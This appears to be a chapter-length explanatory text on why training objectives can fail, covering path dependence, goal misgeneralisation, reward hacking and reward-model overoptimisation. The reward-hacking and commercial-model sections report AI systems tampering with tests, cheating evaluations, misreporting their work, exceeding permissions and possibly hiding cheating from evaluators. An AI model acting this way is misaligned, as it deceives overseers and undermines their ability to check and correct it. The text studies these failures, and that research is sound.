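The two-parameter model from the section on slow convergence gives a rough estimate of how much a feature can contribute to the initial loss and still be only half learned. If every feature starts at 0.0001, training has half learned a feature of strength 0.42 by time 10, and has made less progress on weaker ones. That feature contributes about 0.087 to the initial loss. By time 100, the half-learned feature has a strength of 0.028 and contributes only 0.0004. Training ten times as long has reduced the contribution by a factor of about 200.

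But the rare feature, which matters in one example out of a hundred, doesn't fit this pattern. It accounts for 0.005 of the initial loss, more than ten times the new cut-off, yet at time 100 the network has learned less than 0.1% of it. So even in this simple model, slack is not a single number, because the same difference in loss is harder to remove when it comes from a few rare examples.

Reducing slack does not fix underspecification. In Carlsmith's example, a model earns a reward for collecting gold coins in places where coins are the only gold objects, so even the strictest training would not penalize a model for wanting gold objects in general.

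Carlsmith leaned towards preferring less slack because it makes the outcome more predictable. Some people accept that human raters will sometimes reward dishonest answers, but hope that slack will let the model become honest anyway. Carlsmith asked why a model that departs from the most rewarded behaviour should depart towards honesty. One possible answer is that honesty is simpler than the alternatives, but this claim about inductive bias needs its own evidence.

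### Path dependence

If slack leaves several outcomes open, the details of a run may decide between them. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. They divide it into eight questions. (A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation.)

| Component | Question |
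|---|---|
| Variance across runs | How much do models trained from different seeds differ? |
| Sensitivity to the set-up | How much do small changes to the training procedure matter? |
| Distinct clusters | Do the models fall into a few separate types or along a continuous range? |
| Stability of clusters | Does a model that has joined one type early in training stay there? |
| Mid-training prediction | Does an inspection halfway through show how the model will turn out? |
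| Early interventions | Do small changes early in training affect the final model? |
| Survival of circuits | Do circuits learned early last until the end? |
| Closed-form bias | Can we tell which finished model is more likely without following the order in which training learned its parts? |

A "no" to the last question indicates high path dependence. Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that the eight properties tend to occur together, but say they have no proof.

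They also suggest two simpler questions. How well do a model's properties midway through training predict its final properties? And how well does the result of one run predict the result of another with slightly different settings? High path dependence should make the first kind of prediction easier. If circuits learned early survive, a laboratory could check a model's goals while the model is still simple enough to examine, and expect the result to remain valid as the model becomes more capable. With low path dependence, a late reorganisation of the network could change the goals the check had found.

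One laboratory's results are useful evidence for others if small details of training don't matter. If they do, a laboratory that copies another's successful recipe with a few changes can't assume that its own model will be equally safe.

Some of the earlier experiments fit this trade-off. With modular addition, one run was a good guide to another, but inspecting the network halfway through training could easily mislead, because it might reveal only memorised answers that the network later discards. BERT's gender correlations depended on the pre-training run, so one run was a poorer guide to another.

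Still, the two kinds of prediction don't have to trade off, and Hebbar and Hubinger leave this open. Both would be easy if every run followed the same smooth path, and neither would work if a random event near the end of training decided the outcome. How path-dependent training appears also depends on what we compare. In the experiments of Manning-Coe and colleagues, path dependence was low in the features that networks learned, but not in how efficiently the networks encoded them.

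Readers of *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* doubted that one answer could cover all of machine learning. One pointed out that transformers of many sizes form "induction heads" at about the same stage of training. These heads let a transformer continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. Another reader noted that reinforcement learning, in which agents influence their own training data, often gives quite different results with different random seeds.

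Slow convergence can also create path dependence, because if training ends early, the model keeps whatever it learned first. In one of Hebbar and Hubinger's diagrams, for example, a path leads from one apparent end state to another, but training stops before the model reaches the second.

Comparing finished models isn't enough to predict which one training will produce. Carlsmith suggested that perhaps the strongest single argument against scheming combines two claims. The first is that gradient descent should favour non-schemers in a comparison of final properties, because schemers do extra reasoning. The second is that slack and path dependence are limited enough for training to reach the model it favours overall. Without the second claim, the first wouldn't show that non-schemers are the likely result.

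### Similar runs and deliberate nudges

Even if many copies of a model trained from random starts end up alike, training could still be path-dependent, because a small deliberate change might have led to a different result.

A toy example from an online discussion of path dependence used a two-layer ReLU network with 500 units per layer, trained to separate two groups of points. Ordinary training produced one boundary between the groups. A second run began with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights and dropped it after about 100 steps. This run produced a different boundary, which was still there at least 5,000 steps later, even though both runs were by then minimising the same loss.

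Suppose only one random start in 10¹⁵ leads to the unusual result. In practice, nobody would find it by repeating the run. But picking one start out of 10¹⁵ takes only about 50 bits of information, since 2⁵⁰ is roughly 10¹⁵, and a simple change to the first hundred steps might be enough to produce the same result. The image classifiers that had first memorised random labels are a larger example, in which a deliberate change led to a solution that ordinary random starts did not reach.

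The people in that discussion largely agreed about the facts but used "path-dependent" differently. One side applied it to a process that a small nudge can redirect. The other side didn't, because the path makes no difference to the runs that the process normally produces.

If training runs from different random starts reach similar results, that is good evidence for predicting the next run of the same recipe. It is weak evidence about a changed recipe, because the change might push training toward a different result. It also doesn't rule out that an early intervention could improve the model.

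### Which version of the argument survives?

Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers a more careful version of the second premise. It proposes that we should expect AIs to have patterns of thinking that training selects because of the behaviour they produce. This still doesn't identify a single outcome, because different motivations can produce the same behaviour. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment, depending on the motivations behind it. It also says the original model left out how an AI's motivations might change as it reflects on them.

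We also need to separate selection from inductive bias, which can be difficult. Commenters on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* discussed which of the two explains a preference for fast thinking. If training penalises long answers, slow thinking earns less reward, so selection favours fast thinking. But a transformer's depth also limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before producing a token, whatever the reward.

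The defensible version of the argument is mainly useful for ruling policies out. Suppose policy B has a clearly higher loss than policy A, the examples responsible for the difference are common in training, and a series of small changes to the network would steadily reduce that difference. Then B probably won't last to the end of a long training run. This doesn't show that A will replace it, because several other policies might remove the same loss. To conclude that A is likely, we also need a reason to think inductive bias favours A over those other policies.

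Evidence about a particular run can strengthen this conclusion. For the classifier, the most useful measurement would be the loss on the 200 exceptions alone, tracked throughout training. If it falls steadily, the network is moving away from the plain colour rule. If it stays flat, the network may be learning slowly or stuck, and the case for A is weaker. Knowing about a stall would improve a forecast here, even though the total loss might hardly show it. Testing the network on new photographs of blue cubes and red spheres would then show whether it has learned shape or memorised the exceptions.

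Developers could also test whether the network can represent A at all. They could train a copy on photographs in which colour and shape are unrelated, so that it has to learn shape, and then return it to the original data. If the copy keeps the shape rule and has a lower loss than the ordinary network, the network can represent A, but ordinary training has not yet reached it. If the copy reverts to colour, something in the original training favours colour despite its higher loss.

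Finally, developers could save the model halfway through training and continue from that point several times, with the data in a different order each time. If all the continuations keep the same rule, the first half of training probably determined it. This would take much less computation than repeating the whole run each time, but it wouldn't show whether a run from a new random start would learn the same rule.

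## What happens when a model fits its training objective but not the intended one?

A model can get nearly all the reward available in training and still not do what its designers want. In goal misgeneralisation, which usually comes from underspecification, the training rewards were correct, but the model learned a different goal that also produced high reward. In reward hacking, which comes from misspecification, the reward function itself rewarded behaviour that the designers did not intend.

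*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes reward hacking from goal misgeneralization by how the unwanted behaviour scores on the training reward. Reward hacking scores well, whereas pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation scores badly because the reward is still higher for pursuing the right one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that one system can have both problems if its designers specify a goal imperfectly and the model then generalises badly from it.

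### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and is the only source of reward. In the original game, the coin is always at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced CoinRun, reports that agents trained for long enough on enough levels learn a nearly optimal policy for every level.

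Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the hazards competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Unlike the hundred copies of BERT, which disagreed with one another about misleading sentences, the agents trained with several random seeds all made the same mistake. Comparing them would not have exposed it, so they had to be tested on a level with the coin in a new place.

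The agents' scores on those levels understate the failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication named after the game, the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. But a control program that just moved and jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from avoiding hazards. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with an invisible coin, and the agent earned almost the same reward as before.

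"Run to the right" is also only one description of what the agents learned. Langosco and colleagues trained the agents with two components, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that predicts how much reward will follow. The critic predicted the most reward when the agent was touching the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor moved the agent through it in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, so the actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

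Langosco and colleagues published the agents' average reward throughout training. By the end, the agents reliably reached the coin in levels like those they had trained on, so training had succeeded by its own measure. Going right and going for the coin earned the same reward in those levels, so even a perfect optimiser could have learned either behaviour. The researchers suggest that inductive bias decides such cases, and that agents tend to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler than the intended one or provides more frequent feedback.

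When the coin's position was random in just 2% of the training levels, agents were much more likely to go for the coin. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in 59% of those levels, it misses 41% of the reward on 2% of the levels, or about 0.8% of the total. By this rough estimate, a difference of less than 1% in training reward was enough to change which goal the agents learned.

### An agent that followed the wrong guide

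In the CoinRun experiment, researchers fixed the coin's position on purpose to cause misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues also describe a case that nobody had planned. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. It received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot was often present and visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it.

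The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always chose a wrong order. The agent followed this bot just as capably and did far worse than it would have by moving at random. It could observe the penalties as they accumulated, so it had the information it needed to stop following the bot and explore.

Shah and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation only when the model can still do the intended task in the new situation, as it could here. When they turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck near the top of the map. They count that as a loss of capability, which is usually less harmful because a stuck agent scores about zero, while an agent that competently follows the wrong bot keeps being penalised.

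With the expert present, the trained agent typically visited the spheres correctly at the first attempt, so there is no sign that training fell short. This evidence is indirect because Shah and colleagues report test scores for this agent but no training curve. They also say that most of their examples were built to show misgeneralisation and therefore provide little evidence of how often it happens in practice.

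### When the reward pays for cheating

Reward hacking is easiest to study when researchers can compute both the training reward and the result they want. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds such a task from a number puzzle, in which a language model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file checks the answer, but the model can edit both. In training, it receives a reward for passing the check and a basic reward for correct formatting. The researchers separately record whether the answer solves the original puzzle, and they never use this true reward in training. They count an attempt as a hack if it passes the check without solving the original puzzle.

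Eight open models were trained on a puzzle by reinforcement learning. Two learned to cheat by using a loophole, and one of these, with 3 billion parameters, ended up cheating about 60% of the time. The other six got better at the puzzle, although they could have used the same loophole.

The researchers then added a stage before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning the models on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model. They kept only solutions that passed the check, a common way to filter such data, but 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were cheats. After fine-tuning, the models still hardly ever cheated. During reinforcement learning, however, several began to exploit the loophole within 100 steps, and one 7-billion-parameter model reached a final cheating rate of over 96%. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to cheat, even after the same fine-tuning.

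Reinforcement learning initially reinforces a behaviour in proportion to how often the model already tries it, so even a few examples of that behaviour in fine-tuning can matter. If fine-tuning raises the probability of a cheat from one in a million to one in a thousand, cheating is still too rare for most people to notice, but reinforcement learning will initially reinforce it a thousand times more strongly.

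In the reward curves published by Khalifa and colleagues, the training reward climbed and the true reward collapsed as the models learned to cheat. Training was therefore succeeding by its own measure. The honest models may have done less well on that measure. Cheating passes the check on every puzzle, including those the model can't solve, so an honest model finished with a lower training reward than it could have had unless it solved them all. It stayed closer to what the designers wanted because it failed to find the behaviour with the highest training reward.

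The curves also suggest a link between slow progress and reward hacking. Some models abandoned correct solutions, but others turned to cheating after their true reward had levelled off. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two small language models trained on medium and hard programming problems. For about ten steps, the models tried to cheat and failed. They then went back to solving the problems honestly, with little success because most were too hard for them. After about 25 steps, they found a form of cheating that worked, and it dominated the rest of training.

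If a model stops improving by legitimate means while a loophole remains open, cheating is the easiest way left to earn more reward, so a stall is good reason to worry. But in the puzzle experiment, the true reward stalled while the training reward kept rising. Developers of real systems often can't measure the true reward, so they could miss such a stall.

### Cheating in commercial models

Companies' own training environments have similar loopholes. Khalifa and colleagues cite several groups that have documented models tampering with tests in such environments. One of these groups, MacDiarmid and colleagues, published a study of production reinforcement learning at Anthropic in November 2025. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that this study and others found that models trained on exploitable coding tasks could later misbehave in tasks far from coding,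 for example by pretending to share their trainers' aims. A model that passes a test by tampering with it still earns the reward, so the tampering does not indicate that optimisation failed.

In June 2026, cheating made it hard to measure what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, was trying to estimate the model's time horizon on software tasks, meaning the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids. Using its standard test software, METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

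| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR also notes that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

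METR published no training curves for GPT-5.6 Sol, so we can't tell whether training failed by its own measure. We also can't be sure what kind of failure the cheating was. It may have earned rewards during training, which would make it reward hacking. Alternatively, the model may have trained on tasks where only honest solutions passed, learned the goal of passing the test, and cheated to reach that goal when METR's tasks allowed it, which would be goal misgeneralisation. To tell which, we would need to know how OpenAI's training reward scored similar behaviour.

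Even people with inside knowledge can find it hard to tell whether a model's unintended behavior fits its training objective. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, gave detailed answers to some harmful requests. Shah and colleagues first suggest that it had trained mostly on harmless questions and had learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have preferred the harmful answers. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings of such answers had been inconsistent. Shah and colleagues leave the case undecided.

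The most recent case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved in late September because of internal test results. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users about its work.

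Jain said the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. But it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says the original report did not identify. A reward for finishing difficult tasks could produce both changes, since a model that gives up less easily may also be more likely to exceed its permissions. This is a guess, because the press reports don't include training curves or describe the rewards. They do show that OpenAI identified the problem by testing the behaviour directly.

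### Is it only unfinished training?

A more optimistic reading is that these models haven't finished learning. On this view, an agent that runs past the coin would learn the intended goal with more data or more optimisation. This reading is right in some cases, and Shah and colleagues provide a clear example.

In Tree Gridworld, an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. The best policy is to chop less when trees are scarce. As the agent became better at chopping, it cleared nearly all the trees, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time. It then learned to leave enough trees standing, and its reward recovered. More training solved the problem because clearing the trees gave the agent the experience with scarcity that it had lacked. The published reward curve also showed the failure as it happened. In a variant where trees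 could not grow back once they were all gone, the agent cut them all down and could not recover.

Other cases needed different data. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, agents collect apples for reward and pick up shields to protect themselves from monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes faced monsters almost the whole time, and in longer episodes they kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes also experienced the period without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes. Another million 25-step episodes would have contained few examples of that period.

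*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) works out when unfinished optimisation can leave an agent with the wrong goal. In the paper, a level is distinguishing if an agent can pursue a substitute goal perfectly there and still score well below the maximum on the true goal. Let α be the share of such levels in training, and scale the total reward for a level to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the substitute loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average shortfall in training is at most α.

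Suppose training stops at some policy within ε of the highest attainable reward. If α is no larger than ε, training could produce the agent with the wrong goal. If a share β of the levels in deployment are distinguishing, and pursuing the substitute goal can lose more than C on each of them, the agent's shortfall there can exceed βC. For example, suppose α is 0.1%, ε is 1%, and every level in deployment is distinguishing (β = 1), with C = 0.8. The agent could then lose more than 80% of the reward in deployment after losing at most 0.1% in training.

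This result partly supports the optimistic reading. As long as α is above zero, the wrong goal usually reduces reward, so better optimisation could in principle remove it. But the reduction may be far too small to notice in a training curve. At α = 0 there is no reduction, so even perfect optimisation would not rule out the wrong goal. The theorem also shows only that such an agent is possible, and because it leaves out inductive bias, it doesn't predict which policy training will find.

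The researchers tested this with a simulated mouse that had to find cheese in a maze. In most training levels the cheese was in the top left corner, and they varied the share of levels where it was somewhere else. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until that share reached about 10%. A game with keys and chests had a similar threshold. In a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, moving it off the dish in 1% of levels was enough to stop agents from heading for the dish instead. Training for substantially longer made agents only slightly more robust in this game.

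Together with the 2% that was enough in CoinRun, these results show that there is no general threshold. They also suggest that extra optimisation helps little when informative cases are rare, which agrees with the two-parameter model of slow convergence.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues had more success when they changed the training objective. Ordinary training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of levels, whereas they tried to minimise the largest regret, which is the gap between the best attainable reward and the reward the agent earns. An automatic adversary searches for levels where this gap is large, and the agent trains more on them. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary selects more levels with the cheese far from the corner. The researchers proved that an agent whose worst regret is at most ε also has an average regret of at most ε on any mix of the same levels.

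The most advanced method tested worked in all three games even when only one training level in 100,000 distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. However, it relied on an exact calculation of the best attainable reward, which is rarely available. With a rougher estimate, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. The approach also needs levels that reveal the wrong goal and a reward that is correct on them.

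The optimistic reading is much weaker for reward hacking, because more optimisation of a flawed reward strengthens whatever behaviour earns it. The two small models in *From Rebound to Remedy* were honest but not very successful at step 20, and further training made cheating their main strategy. The paper suggests that their honest attempts helped them cheat by teaching them what a passing answer looks like. (The next section covers a related problem, overoptimisation of reward models.) Greater capability doesn't necessarily help with goal misgeneralisation either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that an agent that gets better at predicting the effects of its actions may plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

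Correcting a flawed reward helps, but it can leave the model's ability to exploit the flaws intact. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, language models were first trained on a coding reward with several loopholes. Before they began to cheat persistently, they became better at predicting what the flawed tests would accept and at reasoning about how to exploit them. Training on a correct reward then suppressed open cheating, but these abilities remained, and cheating returned quickly when the flawed reward was restored. The speed of the return suggests that the correct reward had suppressed the behaviour without removing what the models had learned.

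This makes it hard to confirm that more training has solved the problem in a commercial model. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was overt enough for OpenAI to detect and report. METR said it might be more concerned if future models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to evade detection. It says that testing a model before release can't determine whether a drop in observed cheating means the model is cheating less or hiding it better.

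Some features of a training run may indicate reward hacking better than its reward does. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, tracked the main directions in which training changed the parameters of models learning mathematical reasoning. These directions shifted substantially more in runs that ended in reward hacking than in clean runs, so they distinguished the two where a stall in the training reward did not. When the researchers restricted the updates to directions taken from a clean reference, hacking began later and the models kept more of their ability to do the task. Using these shifts as a warning also requires a clean reference, which developers who don't know about a loophole may not have.

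## In training on human preferences, does better optimisation bring a model closer to what people want?

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to every question, so developers ask people to compare answers and train the model on their choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores any answer, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Agents that hack a reward usually exploit a fault in a test or scoring rule, but a language model can also learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

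Better optimisation in the second step raises the reward model's score. Whether people also get better answers depends on how accurately the reward model scores the language model's answers, which change during training.

### From comparisons to a reward

Suppose a person compares two answers to a prompt x and prefers y₁ to y₂. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of this choice depends only on the difference between two hidden scores:

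P(y₁ preferred) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that people will prefer either one. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training the reward model minimises −ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) over all the comparisons, where y₁ is the answer people chose and y₂ is the one they rejected. This is the cross-entropy for predicting their choices.

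The second step starts from a reference model, usually a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on good answers. They adjust its parameters to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to each answer. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, take the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become, and average this over the answers the trained model gives. If its typical answers are ten times as likely as before, the divergence is about 2.3 nats. The penalty, whose strength is β, helps the model keep what it learned earlier and keeps it near the kind of answers that people compared.

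### An accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Developers mostly judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of answers that it ranks in the same order as people's true preferences. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the speed of training depends on a different property, reward variance. This is half the average squared difference between the reward model's scores for two answers that the language model generates independently to the same prompt. Unlike accuracy, which depends only on the order of the scores, reward variance depends on how far apart they are.

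Their main theorem gives a minimum training time. If V is the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least

C · V^(−1/3),

where C depends on the size of the increase, the penalty, the maximum length of an answer and the network, but not on V. A thousandfold fall in variance therefore raises the bound tenfold. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's score.

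This follows from the slope pᵢ(rᵢ − J) in the discussion of reinforcement learning and local minima, where pᵢ is the probability of answer i, rᵢ is its reward and J is the expected reward. Over all answers, the sizes of these slopes add up to the average distance of a reward from its mean, which is never more than the standard deviation √V. So if the reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer the language model is likely to produce, the surface is almost flat in every direction, even if there is a much better answer that the language model rarely produces.

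*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) had already shown that low reward variance makes the gradient vanish, including under PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Adam, the standard optimiser, rescales the gradient of a whole batch, but a prompt with low variance still contributes almost nothing compared with the others. Razin and colleagues proved that the higher derivatives are also small when the variance is low, so the gradient can't grow quickly the way it does when training leaves a saddle point. Training therefore plateaus, as in supervised learning, but the length of the plateau depends on the reward model.

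A perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model more slowly than an inaccurate one. For example, suppose a language model gives each of 100 possible answers a probability of 1%. Reward model A ranks all 4,950 pairs of answers correctly, but its scores are evenly spaced between 0 and 0.01. Reward model B gives the best answer a score of 1 and the other 99 answers scores very close to 0, in exactly the wrong order.

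| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 2% |
| Reward variance | 0.0000085 | 0.0099 |
| Initial slope towards the best answer | 0.00005 | 0.0099 |

The variances differ by a factor of about 1,200, so the theorem's minimum time is about ten times as long for A. A's initial pull towards the best answer is 200 times weaker, so the real delay can be much longer than the minimum.

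Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any starting model, some perfectly accurate reward model makes the true reward rise arbitrarily slowly, while some almost completely inaccurate one raises it in a time at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the starting probability of a suitably good answer. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models raise the true reward quickly and others slowly, so they don't conclude that accuracy is harmful. Reward model B works because the one answer it scores highly happens to be good. If it had given the score of 1 to the worst answer, training would have moved the model just as fast towards that answer.

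Multiplying all of A's scores by 100 would raise the variance 10,000-fold, but it would also amplify the sampling noise, because real training estimates the slopes from a sample of answers. Razin and colleagues tried rescaling in preliminary experiments, and it didn't change the pattern of their results.

### What the experiments on reward variance found

Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used another reward model to supply the "true" preferences. They trained the language model on seven different rewards. Five came from reward models trained on different mixtures of the language model's own answers and answers from a public dataset. The sixth moved the true scores closer together without changing their order, and the seventh was the true reward itself. All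 the scores were on a common scale. The table shows five of the seven rewards.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained only on the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward model trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Reward model trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
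| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned reward models even worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures are rough because there were few rewards to compare, and including the deliberately squeezed one was bound to lower the correlation for accuracy.

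The learned reward models lost their advantage with longer training. When a model was trained on them, its true reward levelled off sooner than when it was trained on the true reward itself, and sometimes fell.

A second set of experiments used public reward models with up to 8 billion parameters to train language models with up to 3 billion. Different reward models worked best for different language models, as the theory predicts, because variance depends on which answers the language model tends to give. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so this rise did not bring a higher true reward.

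The theory assumes that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. Its comparison of accurate and inaccurate reward models also applies only to a "tabular" model, which, unlike any real language model, has a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. Still, the main predictions held in experiments with ordinary language models and sampled gradients.

Other researchers have used the connection to speed up training. *MMR1* (2025) proves the complementary result that, for a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, the expected improvement is at least proportional to a prompt's reward variance, and uses this to select prompts. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) spreads out the scores within a group of answers while keeping their average and order. Neither method corrects a reward model that ranks answers wrongly, so with such a model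 they could just cause the harm sooner.

### Too much progress

The harm from optimising too far against a reward model follows a fairly regular pattern. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by replacing human raters with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its judgements to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, optimised against those, and scored the results with the gold model. At first, the smaller model's score and the gold score both rose. Later, the gold score fell while the smaller model's score kept rising, which is overoptimisation.

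One of their methods, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model's parameters alone. The model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The divergence from the original model is then ln n − (n − 1)/n, by the standard formula. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold reward follows

R(d) = d(α − γd),

where α and γ are positive constants estimated from the data. The slope of this curve is α − 2γd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/2γ, with a value of α²/4γ. At twice that distance, which is four times the divergence, the whole gain has gone. The table uses invented constants, α = 1 and γ = 0.2.

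| Answers to choose from (n) | Divergence in nats | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 19.7 | 0.50 |

In this example, choosing among ten answers already yields 72% of the largest possible gain, and the gain declines slowly after its peak. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions then held in one test up to n = 60,000.

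For reinforcement learning, the best-fitting curve was R(d) = d(α − γ ln d), with different constants. It peaks where ln d = α/γ − 1. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a given number of nats does not mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose the score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for a high score then still raises the true reward, by an average of half a point for every point of score. For the true reward to fall, the errors must get worse as training changes the language model. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep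 rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

Larger reward models were overoptimised less, as were those trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Weak evidence also suggested that two reward models with the same validation loss hold up equally well under optimisation, regardless of their size and amount of training data. If this is right, a reward model's validation loss is a useful predictor of how far a language model can safely be optimised against it. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from this optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but peaked at almost the same divergence.

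In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty on divergence helped less than intended. Runs with different penalties had the same gold reward once they had moved the same distance from the starting model. A stronger penalty only made a run settle sooner, with much the same effect as stopping it early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### How many comparisons does it take to go further?

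Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the safe amount of optimisation grows with the number of human comparisons. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (a number here, not the function above). The best of n such draws exceeds the average by roughly σ√(2 ln n). M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and we know nothing about the rest, so even a perfect use of the data can do little better than find the best of those 2M. The largest possible gain is

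σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the allowed divergence and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt.

More optimisation can help when K is the smaller of the two terms. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), the comparisons contain no information to support a further gain, however good the optimiser is. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises this limit by only about 2.3 nats. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the largest possible gain by about 37%.

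They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, using best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The peak gold reward grew in line with the square root of ln M, and clearly not in proportion to M or √M. With the smallest reward model, plain ln M fitted about as well, so the exact form can't be determined from those runs. For the two larger ones, trained on noiseless labels, the square root fitted significantly better. When they added noise that changed a third of the labels, the fits were slightly worse but the trend remained.

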